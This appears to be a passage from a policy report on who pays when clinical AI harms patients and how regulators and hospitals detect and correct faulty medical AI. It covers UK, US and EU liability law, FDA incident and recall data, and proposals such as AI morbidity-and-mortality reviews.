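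She could sue the developer for negligence, but she would have to show that the company was careless in how it built or tested the product, or in what it told buyers. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the Taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. A company that sells software for finding lung tumours can hardly argue that a missed tumour was unforeseeable. The limit matters more when a doctor asks a general-purpose chatbot a question.

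In a product liability claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a patient would not have to prove that anyone was careless. She would have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are generally entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. One missed tumour doesn't show a defect, because good software misses some too. She would need evidence that the software missed more than it should have, perhaps in patients like her, and the hospital and developer hold most of that evidence.

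She may not get that far, because Parliament wrote the Act with physical goods in mind. Clyde & Co think a chatbot may not count as a product, but radiology equipment with built-in AI might. The Act could therefore cover a tumour-detection program that comes inside a scanner but not the same program when the hospital runs it over the internet.

Medical Protection's *"Widening gulf" between AI and the law* (2026) calls this unfair to doctors and the NHS, and asks the government to class AI systems as products. Medical Protection supports doctors facing claims, so it has an interest in moving the cost elsewhere, but many others share its prediction about who will get sued. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS in England, says in its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that patients are "far more likely" to pursue the NHS organisation than the developer. The Law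 Commission is reviewing the 1987 Act. In July 2026, Clyde & Co expected a consultation later that year and thought any change might take some time after that.

Many people affected by these rules are dissatisfied with them. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA (2026), summarised 761 responses to the National Commission's call for evidence, which closed in February. Between 77% and 88% of respondents in the main groups said the law on liability for healthcare AI was insufficient or had gaps. Among patients and the public, 75% chose the stronger answer, that existing laws are unfit for AI. About half of health professionals and healthcare providers agreed. In industry, 62% said the law works in most cases but leaves some uncertainty, and 14% thought it sufficient.

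These respondents chose to take part, so the percentages don't show what the whole country thinks. They also contradict the Taskforce less than they seem to, because even if courts can resolve every dispute under existing law, people can still think the courts hold the wrong party liable. Some respondents wanted the health professional to be liable, others the hospital or the manufacturer, and many wanted to divide liability between them.

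### How contracts move the cost

The contract between a hospital and a developer can determine how they split the cost of compensating a patient. Suppose the hospital pays a patient £400,000, and its contract requires the developer to cover losses from software faults up to £100,000 per claim. The hospital then bears the remaining £300,000. The developer would pay the full amount if there were no cap, and the hospital might recover nothing if the contract had no such clause.

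The hospital can also seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets a party that has paid compensation recover a share from anyone else liable for the same damage. But the developer must itself be liable to the patient, so the hospital can recover nothing under the Act if the software isn't a product and the company wasn't careless. A contract can avoid this problem because the developer can agree to pay for errors it would not otherwise be liable for.

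NHS Resolution tells hospitals to make manufacturers hold enough insurance and to set out a clear way of recovering money from them. It warns that hospitals that accept the risk themselves could face additional liability. The National Commission also wants contracts to divide the work of controlling risks. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* says the aim is partly to keep front-line staff from carrying all the responsibility after a system goes into use. A large hospital group can probably negotiate such terms, but a small clinic with less bargaining power than the developer may have to accept whatever it offers.

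The radiologist probably won't pay anything himself. NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence claims over NHS care, including care in which staff used AI in ways that their hospital hadn't approved. The patient can therefore get compensation even if a doctor broke the hospital's rules. But because the schemes pay, the threat of damages can't do much to change how NHS doctors behave, though an investigation or a complaint to their professional regulator still might.

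### The United States, the European Union and elsewhere

American patients have similar claims, mostly under state law. An opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review lists malpractice, for clinicians' decisions; product liability, for defective design, poor warnings or undisclosed updates; and corporate negligence, for hospitals that deploy software unsafely or don't monitor it. The article criticizes the lack of a national approach, which means liability can fall inconsistently on developers, clinicians and hospitals.

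How the FDA reviewed a device can also determine whether a patient may sue its maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one. Most AI devices go through this easier kind of review, so their makers usually aren't protected from such claims. American law therefore contains a version of the performance view, in which a strong enough test before sale largely replaces liability afterwards, even if the device later fails in a different hospital.

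The European Union has moved the other way. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If the imaginary patient lived in France and the software was new enough, she could claim from the developer without proving carelessness. She would still have to show a defect and a causal link, but a court could order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, and she had shown that a defect or causal link was likely, the court could presume it. These rules address the difficulty of proof that Lawton and colleagues described in English law.

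Few countries have liability rules written specifically for clinical AI. WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025) reports a survey answered by 50 of the 53 countries in the World Health Organization's European region. Only four (8%) had liability standards for AI in health. The other 46 still have ordinary laws on negligence and defective products, so an injured patient there may still have a claim, but she may have to go to court to find out how those laws apply.

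### When a developer has a reason to fix a fault

One public body told the National Commission that the present law may fail to encourage proper management of the full range of harms from AI. Suppose, for example, that a fault will injure 100 patients, fair compensation would be £50,000 each, and the developer could remove the fault for £200,000. The injuries cost £5 million, so the fault should be fixed. But the developer has a financial reason to fix it only if more than 4% of the injuries lead to payment. If 2% do, it expects to pay £100,000, which is less than the fix costs, whereas at 10% it expects to pay £500,000.

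Several things have to happen before an injury leads to payment. Suppose 30% of the injured patients find out that an error harmed them, 20% of those make a claim, and half of the claims succeed. Then 3% of the injuries lead to payment, and the total is £150,000. The developer's decision depends on how much of that it has to pay:

| | Total paid to patients | Developer pays | Worth buying the £200,000 fix? |
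|---|---|---|---|
| 30% find out, developer bears 40% of the cost | £150,000 | £60,000 | No |
| 30% find out, developer bears all of it | £150,000 | £150,000 | No |
| 60% find out, developer bears 40% | £300,000 | £120,000 | No |
| 60% find out, developer bears all of it | £300,000 | £300,000 | Yes |

With these numbers, the fix is worth buying if the developer pays for everything and more patients are told about errors, but neither change is enough alone. A law like the EU directive could also help by making claims easier to win. If 80% of claims succeeded instead of 50%, the total in the second row would rise to £240,000, and the fix would be worth buying.

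A real company may fix the fault anyway to protect its reputation or keep its customers, or because its staff don't want to hurt anyone. The arithmetic also assumes that the company knows about the fault. If it expects a court to see its internal tests, it may prefer not to search thoroughly for faults, unless the law also treats failing to search as carelessness.

Delays in discovering harm weaken the incentive further. NHS Resolution notes that harm from some AI devices may take several years to become clear, and that current product liability law may not cover delayed harm. A start-up that sells cancer software this year may have closed by the time the missed cancers are discovered. Even if it still exists, it can't pay more in damages than it has. Compulsory insurance, which Utah accepts as one way for companies in its pilots to cover malpractice claims, can make up the shortfall. But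 it preserves the incentive only if the insurer charges more for riskier software. Clyde & Co warn that many policies may neither clearly cover nor exclude losses from AI, and an insurer that hasn't decided whether it covers a risk is unlikely to be pricing it carefully.

### Developers that accept liability

Some developers have voluntarily accepted liability for their software. Digital Diagnostics, an American company, has done so for the results of its system, which detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without an eye specialist reading them. This makes sense for software that works alone, because it would be hard to justify holding the clinic staff who take the photographs liable for a diagnosis they can't check.

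A hospital can learn something about the product from such a promise. If one system wrongly clears ten times as many patients as another, its developer should expect to face more claims and pay more to keep the same promise. Doctronic originally tried to rule out malpractice liability altogether in its terms of service, which gave patients no such reassurance.

But a promise to accept liability also costs a developer little if patients rarely discover the errors. In the example above, a developer that accepted liability for all 100 injuries would expect to pay only £100,000 if 2% led to payment. The promise might also cover only patients for whom the product is authorised, or only photographs of a certain quality, and errors may be least likely in those cases. A hospital should read the exclusions before it treats the promise as evidence of safety.

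A promise is also harder to make for software that advises a doctor, because the developer doesn't control whether she reads the advice or what she does with it. The National Commission's call for evidence asked people to consider two such cases, one where the professional follows a wrong answer and one where she overrides a right one. A developer could reasonably accept most of the blame in the first case and none in the second. In practice, the two sides might spend years arguing about whether the doctor should have noticed the error.

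### Caution and delay

The usual argument against more liability is that it makes people too cautious. In the WHO survey, 86% of countries named legal uncertainty as a barrier to adopting AI, more than the 78% that named cost. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record agreement that unclear liability was a significant obstacle in Britain. In *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, the technology trade body techUK reports that its members said unclear liability creates a climate of fear.

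These are opinions about what slows adoption, and they come partly from companies that would like less legal risk. The same WHO survey found that 64% of countries were already using AI to help with diagnosis, so legal uncertainty hasn't stopped them, although it may have delayed some hospitals. The complaint is about unclear rules more than strict ones. Nearly all the countries surveyed thought that clear liability rules for manufacturers, hospitals and users would help adoption (UN News, 2025). A developer that knew it would pay for every software fault could buy insurance and raise its price.

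A better argument for worrying about strict liability is that it may lead developers to withdraw products that save lives. Suppose a tool catches 500 cancers that radiologists would have missed, but causes them to miss 100 others that they would have caught. Radiologists catch 400 more cancers overall, but the developer may have to compensate the 100 patients and gets nothing from the 500. If 10% of the 100 injuries lead to payments of £50,000 each, the developer expects to pay £500,000, and it may withdraw the tool if its profit before these payments is smaller than that.

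Both the software's benefits and its harms affect what the hospital pays in compensation. The hospital was already paying for some of the cancers that its radiologists missed, so at the same 10% rate, 400 fewer missed cancers would save it £2 million. This is a good reason to keep the hospital liable to the patient, since liability gives it a financial incentive to adopt software that does more good than harm. The hospital can share the saving with the developer through a higher price and still make it pay for faults that the developer could have fixed. Many hospitals lack the skill to arrange this, because they would need to know how many cancers they were missing before they adopted the software.

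English law also puts some pressure on clinicians who avoid AI. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is good at finding tumours. A patient could argue that he was negligent, especially if he had no logical reason for refusing. This pressure is probably weak at first, because under the Bolam test he isn't negligent if a responsible body of radiologists also reads scans without AI and can defend doing so. The pressure grows after most of the profession has adopted the software, when fewer radiologists need persuading.

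Defensive practice also takes time. Clyde & Co recommend that a clinician who uses a chatbot document why she used it, what prompt she gave it, how she applied the answer to the patient and why she agreed with it. If that takes two minutes for each of 30 patients a day, she loses an hour. The time might be well spent on difficult cases, where writing down her reasons could make her notice that the answer doesn't fit the patient. For routine cases, she will probably paste the same sentence each time, which protects nobody and makes poor evidence in court.

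Some of the records that lawyers want would be useful even if nobody sued. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record which version of each tool was in use and when, to set thresholds for detecting drift, and to give staff a way to report problems upwards. A hospital that does this because it fears a claim may find a fault it would otherwise have missed. But NHS Resolution mostly presents the records as a way to defend against claims, and its list of topics doesn't include telling patients when the software has harmed them. In the example above, if twice as many patients found out, total compensation would double, and the fix would be worth buying if the developer had to pay all of that compensation.

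## Whether regulators and hospitals find and correct unsafe systems

A lawsuit usually ends years after the injury and mostly helps the person who brought it. Regulators and hospitals can protect later patients by getting the software changed or switched off. But first someone has to notice that a patient was harmed, suspect the software, and report it to a body with the power to investigate and act.

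Many faults are never investigated because too few of the injuries they cause are reported. Suppose a fault injures one patient a week. Staff notice that something went wrong in half the cases, suspect the software in 20% of those, and report 30% of their suspicions. Only 3% of the injuries lead to a report, so the first report arrives, on average, after 33 injuries, or about eight months. If the regulator waits for three reports before it investigates, the average wait is 100 injuries, or nearly two years. Doubling any one of the three percentages would halve these waits.

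### A navigation system for sinus surgery

Regulators may receive a hundred reports about a system and still not know whether its software is at fault. The TruDi navigation system shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are during an operation. It had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent announced in 2021 that it would use machine learning. Until then, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. By late 2025 it had received at least 100 more, including 10 injuries, according to Vice. Many alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were.

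That is a rise from fewer than three reports a year to about 25. But the reports don't show how many operations surgeons did with TruDi. If they used it nine times as often after the update, the rate of problems per operation may not have changed. Lawsuits may also have prompted more reports. Tom's Hardware cautions that the FDA's reports are incomplete and don't establish that AI caused the increase. Acclarent's parent company, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that no evidence links the AI to the injuries. Acclarent says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it, according to MedBound Times.

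An investigator could learn a lot by counting the operations before and after the update, and by running data from the disputed operations through both versions of the software. The companies probably hold most of the data and software needed, so the investigator would need the power to demand them.

### What incident reports leave out

American manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain problems with medical devices to the FDA. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

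*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two product types, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. These counts don't show that the two are the most dangerous AI products on the market, because their makers may be more careful about reporting, and nobody can calculate rates without knowing how often people use each device. A remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

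Many reports also lack the facts an investigator would need first. None of the 943 included the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% had no information on whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports for devices in general.

The categories can mislead too. The database recorded two deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor, but one family said the death was unrelated to the device and the other gave no sign that it was involved. In another report, a patient had serious chest pain after a heart scan analysis came back negative. The manufacturer, HeartFlow, investigated and blamed a human analyst, so Babic and colleagues think it was wrong to record this as an injury from the device. That is debatable, because if the product needs an analyst, the analyst's mistakes are part of how well it works. Leaving them out would repeat the problem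 with autopilots, where only the pilot could be at fault.

Other researchers have also struggled to identify the AI's role. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covers 429 reports and classes 25% as potentially related to AI. Another 35% contained too little information to tell whether they were.

Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* reports a separate analysis of 266 safety events, of which 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed and 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithm. A test on clean stored records would miss most of the data acquisition problems. Users recognised the danger and stepped in before any harm occurred in 4% of the events. This probably understates how often they do so, because someone who catches a mistake in time has little reason to report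 it.

Better forms would help with missing dates and locations, but some AI faults don't appear in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No individual result is clearly a malfunction, since a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease may not have it. The fault appears only when someone looks at all 100 results together, and no doctor or patient is in a position to report that. The same is true of software that makes more mistakes with one ethnic group than another. Doctors who ignore a triage tool because they find it useless are also unlikely to report it.

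People often fail to report harm from ordinary devices too. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists several reasons, including that staff don't connect the harm with the device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where reporting is uncommon. The first is probably the hardest to fix with AI, because a doctor may not think of the software when it fails to flag a patient with sepsis, whereas a surgeon can see that a clamp has snapped.

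### Recalls and missing tests

When a company recalls a device, someone has at least found a fault and acted on it. In the United States, a recall can mean removing a product or correcting it, for instance with new software.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices in November 2024 (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices cleared the same way. This timing suggests that many of the faults were present from the start, when better testing might have found them.

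Devices with no reported clinical validation were also more likely to be recalled, with an odds ratio of 2.8 (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if companies recalled 4% of the validated devices, that ratio would imply recalls of about 10% of the others. This is some of the best evidence for the performance view from products already on sale, because it suggests testing before launch keeps faulty products out of hospitals.

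The link may be weaker than it looks, though. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, 43 of which companies had recalled:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

These raw figures agree with Lee and colleagues. But much of the gap disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices. Devices without information about a study then had an estimated 39% higher risk of recall at any given time than devices with it, with a plausible range from 16% lower to 252% higher. Whether the AI came as part of a machine predicted recall much better. Companies had recalled 12% of products that included a machine and 2% of software-only products.

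A scanner can fail in many ways that have nothing to do with AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons for recalling 40 AI devices, including low battery life, a probe handle that might crack and lubricating grease that left marks on images of the head. Clinical validation could hardly have prevented the handle problem. Some other faults were much closer to the AI's job, such as low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis.

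Ren and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of validation because they adjusted for the problems people had reported with each device. If poorly tested devices get recalled because they cause more of those problems, this adjustment hides part of the harm done by poor testing. Neither study can settle how large the effect is, and a spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the numbers in the first study.

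Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a badly tested device may never be recalled if nobody monitors it. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But publicly traded companies may also sell to more hospitals, and so have more users to discover faults in their devices.

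Most recalls don't seem to result from incident reports. Lin and colleagues found that 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no adverse event report, although companies had recalled 39% of the devices with a report and only 4% of those without. In the data from Ren and colleagues, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in the FDA's database and no matching safety notice in 18 European countries. The searches may have missed some reports or notices, but companies probably found many of the faults through their own tests or through complaints that never reached the database. If so, the public depends heavily on how thoroughly each company looks for faults, and a thorough company pays for recalls that a less careful competitor avoids.

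Recalls can also remain unresolved for years after a fault is found. When Lee and colleagues finished their search, 108 of the 182 recalls were unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. Some of the companies may have fixed most of their machines by then, but the database doesn't show how many patients were still exposed to the faults.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could grant clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. A device with no follow-up evidence would then go off sale, whereas now it stays on sale until someone proves that it is faulty.

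### What the FDA asks for after approval

The FDA has begun to ask companies to look for faults themselves. In draft guidance from 2025, quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, it told manufacturers that they "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" to detect and respond to changes in performance. Such a plan could catch the wrong probabilities given for the 100 patients, because the company would look at results for whole groups. But a company can ignore FDA guidance without breaking a rule, although it must still report serious injuries and malfunctions by law.

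The FDA has a separate procedure for software updates, called a predetermined change control plan. A company tells the FDA in advance which changes it means to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has no comparable list of permitted updates and tests. The weakness of a change control plan is that it covers only the changes the company makes, and not changes at a hospital, such as buying a new scanner or starting to treat older patients.

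Babic and colleagues propose that companies report every three months on significant changes to their training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use the software, and that they also check whether similar patients get similar results. These reports would be more useful than another malfunction form, but companies would still write them, so the FDA would need to check some of them against hospitals' data.

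None of this covers software that the law doesn't count as a medical device. Since 2016, American law has exempted decision-support software if, among other conditions, it doesn't analyse medical images and it lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption makes sense if clinicians catch errors through that review, but the experiments with planted errors suggest that they often won't. Makers of exempt software also don't have to file device reports, so a nurse who suspects that a product is unsafe may have nobody to tell except her hospital and the vendor.

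### Enforcing a claim about accuracy

State law can cover some products that the FDA doesn't. In 2024, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records, over the company's claims about the software's accuracy. In a case like this, the dispute is about whether the advertised figure is true, so the state doesn't have to find a harmed patient and avoids the most difficult steps between an injury and a correction. An investigator can use the rule of three to check whether a company has reviewed enough summaries to support its advertised error rate.

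Supporters of the performance view should welcome this kind of enforcement, because hospitals can't rely on performance figures if companies can exaggerate them without penalty. But it is also an accountability structure, and the state can use it only against companies that publish performance figures. A hospital can get figures from other companies by refusing to buy software unless the contract states an error rate and how the company measured it.

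### What hospitals can afford

Hospitals have to find the faults in software that no regulator monitors. Following the guidance that the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI issued in September 2025 takes a lot of work. According to Cohen's interview with the Harvard Gazette, hospitals should continually test their AI tools and monitor their quality, with more frequent checks where the risk to patients is greater. They should also tell patients, where appropriate, when AI directly affects their care, and sometimes ask for consent. Cohen expects that a hospital will need a multidisciplinary committee to do all this and to keep measuring accuracy, errors, harm and bias.

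Telling patients that software read their scans could make faults easier to find. If a tumour turns up later, a patient can tell her new doctor that software read the earlier scan, and the doctor may then report the possible error.

Cohen thinks the recommendations are good, but that many hospitals probably couldn't follow them if they took them seriously. Most American hospitals are small community hospitals, and many can't afford to vet a complex algorithm, which can cost several hundred thousand dollars. A small hospital that can't pay has to go without the software or use it unchecked. If it goes without, its patients may lose the most, since AI could be especially useful where specialists are scarce. Cohen adds that companies may have trained the software on data from those same patients.

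He complains that hospitals repeat each other's evaluations and don't share what they learn. If 50 hospitals each spend $400,000 to vet the same product, they spend $20 million in total. If three-quarters of that work would be the same everywhere, they could share one $300,000 evaluation and each spend another $100,000 to evaluate the product with their own patients and staff. The total would be $5.3 million, or $106,000 per hospital.

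Hospitals can't share all of the work, because the right settings differ between them, as the alert thresholds for Epic's sepsis score did. But every hospital could learn from a shared evaluation which faults to look for. Sharing the evaluation after launch would also help them recognize a fault that injures one patient a year at each of 50 hospitals, since each injury looks like bad luck until someone sees all 50 cases.

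The Biden administration wanted private "assurance labs" to vet algorithms against agreed standards, in partnership with the government. Cohen said that the Trump administration accepted that there was a problem but disliked this solution, and had not yet fully explained what it would do instead.

### Meetings about failures

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality meetings to review cases that ended badly and decide what to change. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose similar meetings for errors and near misses that involve AI. Their reason is that monitoring can show that a model's accuracy has dropped but rarely explains why a particular patient got the wrong drug.

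A review would go through five steps:

1. Someone detects an error or near miss, for example from a clinician's report or an audit.
2. The clinician fills in a standard form that covers what the software received, what it produced, what a safe answer would have been and what staff did next.
3. The hospital preserves the evidence, including the software version and any logs.
4. A group that includes clinicians and specialists in software and patient safety reviews the case.
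5. The group assigns a correction to a named person, with a deadline, and checks that it happens.

In one of their examples, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks a new doctor to renew her methotrexate. Patients with this disease normally take the drug once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. Her pill bottle says "daily", her old records don't say how often she should take it, and the language model recommends renewing the daily dose. Mui and colleagues sort each case under four headings, which for this one come out roughly like this:

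| Heading | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| Trigger (what exposed the weakness) | Incomplete records and a wrong label on the bottle |
| Mechanism (how the risk arose) | The model accepted the label and missed a well-known danger |
| Clinical pathway (how it affected care) | A recommendation that could cause severe poisoning if the doctor followed it |
| Corrective action | An automatic check on how often patients take methotrexate, and review by a pharmacist |

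A simple rule that stops every daily methotrexate order for arthritis would work without any improvement to the language model, and it would still work with the next model. A supporter of the performance view who looked only at overall accuracy would probably not have thought of this rule, because one methotrexate error in thousands of answers barely changes the average.

The meetings are meant to be free of blame so that staff will speak openly, but Mui and colleagues also want them to have authority. They think the group that runs the meetings should be independent of the people who develop or sell the AI, report to the hospital's safety committee, and be able to assign corrections to clinical staff, software staff and vendors. It should also have a rule for when to go to a regulator. They warn that without such powers, the meetings may only describe failures. A hospital can't force a large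 vendor to rewrite its software, so the group's strongest power over a vendor may be to recommend that the hospital stop using the product.

The evidence for the idea is still very thin. Mui and colleagues tried their headings on five example cases, which they produced by giving written patient descriptions to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but both had helped write the proposal, and the test didn't involve a real hospital meeting. No one knows whether the meetings prevent injuries. The meetings can also review only cases in which someone suspected the AI, so they miss those in which staff never made the connection.

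American law may let hospitals keep the records of such meetings confidential, which makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes but may also prevent the injured patient from ever seeing the findings. A hospital that wants to be fair to her as well as safer for others has to explain the error to her separately.

Local meetings will miss faults that occur across many hospitals but rarely in any one of them. England's national safety investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), can look across the whole health service. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) says that HSSIB has opened an investigation into ambient voice technology, which listens to consultations and drafts the notes.

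### The missing evidence from routine care

Hardly anyone has measured what these structures do in ordinary hospitals, which is the main weakness in the case for all of them. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of how hospitals and regulators oversee clinical AI after its development. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring, but contained little mature evidence from systems in routine use. One review covered 39 sources on monitoring, and only nine described a method that anyone had tested or used in a clinic. Three of the 39 dealt with monitoring for fairness between patient groups, and only one of those described its use in practice. In another review, 84% of frameworks for introducing AI covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after the software was in use.

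El Arab and colleagues also warn that the reviews often cite the same influential papers, so 25 reviews that recommend oversight don't amount to 25 independent findings that it works. Some hospitals may monitor their software well without publishing anything about it, so this doesn't show that oversight fails. But critics are right that the published evidence hasn't shown that accountability structures work, and people who demand outcome trials of software can't reasonably exempt these structures from the same demand.

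A trial could supply some of the missing evidence by introducing these structures at hospitals in random order. Take 40 hospitals that use the same sepsis score:

1. For three months, nothing changes at any of them.
2. Every three months after that, a randomly chosen group of eight hospitals starts to receive monthly reports on how well the score is working.
3. Three, six or nine months later, again chosen at random, a named officer at each hospital gets a duty to respond to the reports within a week and the power to suspend the score.
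4. Throughout the trial, outside reviewers examine a random sample of patient records from every hospital, without knowing which stage it has reached.

After 27 months, every hospital would have had both the reports and the officer. An ethics committee should find this easier to accept than a trial that permanently leaves some hospitals without checks, especially as the organisers couldn't set up all 40 hospitals at once. The random order separates the effect of the new arrangements from other changes over the same period, such as a new drug or a bad flu season.

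Introducing the reports before the officer gets her powers would test the two views. If patients do better once the reports start but don't improve further once she has her powers, measurement was enough, at least in these hospitals. If they do better only once someone has to act on the reports, the supporters of accountability are right about safety.

The researchers couldn't use the hospitals' own incident reports to measure harm. Monitoring makes staff look for problems, so the number of reports would probably rise even as patients became safer. The trial therefore needs outside reviewers. They would also have to count patients harmed while the score was switched off, because an officer who suspends good software too readily can injure people.

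Severe injuries would be too rare to be the main measure. To detect a fall from two injuries per 1,000 patients to one, reviewers would have to read about 23,500 records from before the change and as many from after it. Late treatment is much more common. If 20% of sepsis patients get their antibiotics late, reviewers would need about 2,600 records from each period to detect a fall to 17%. Both estimates would have to be raised because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar results.

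Serious software faults may be rare too. If a hospital has one every ten years on average, 40 hospitals would have about nine in 27 months, some of them before the officers had any power. A trial with so few faults could easily show no benefit from officers who would have been very useful in a worse year. The researchers could add hospitals or include the test described earlier, which uses false drops in sensitivity.
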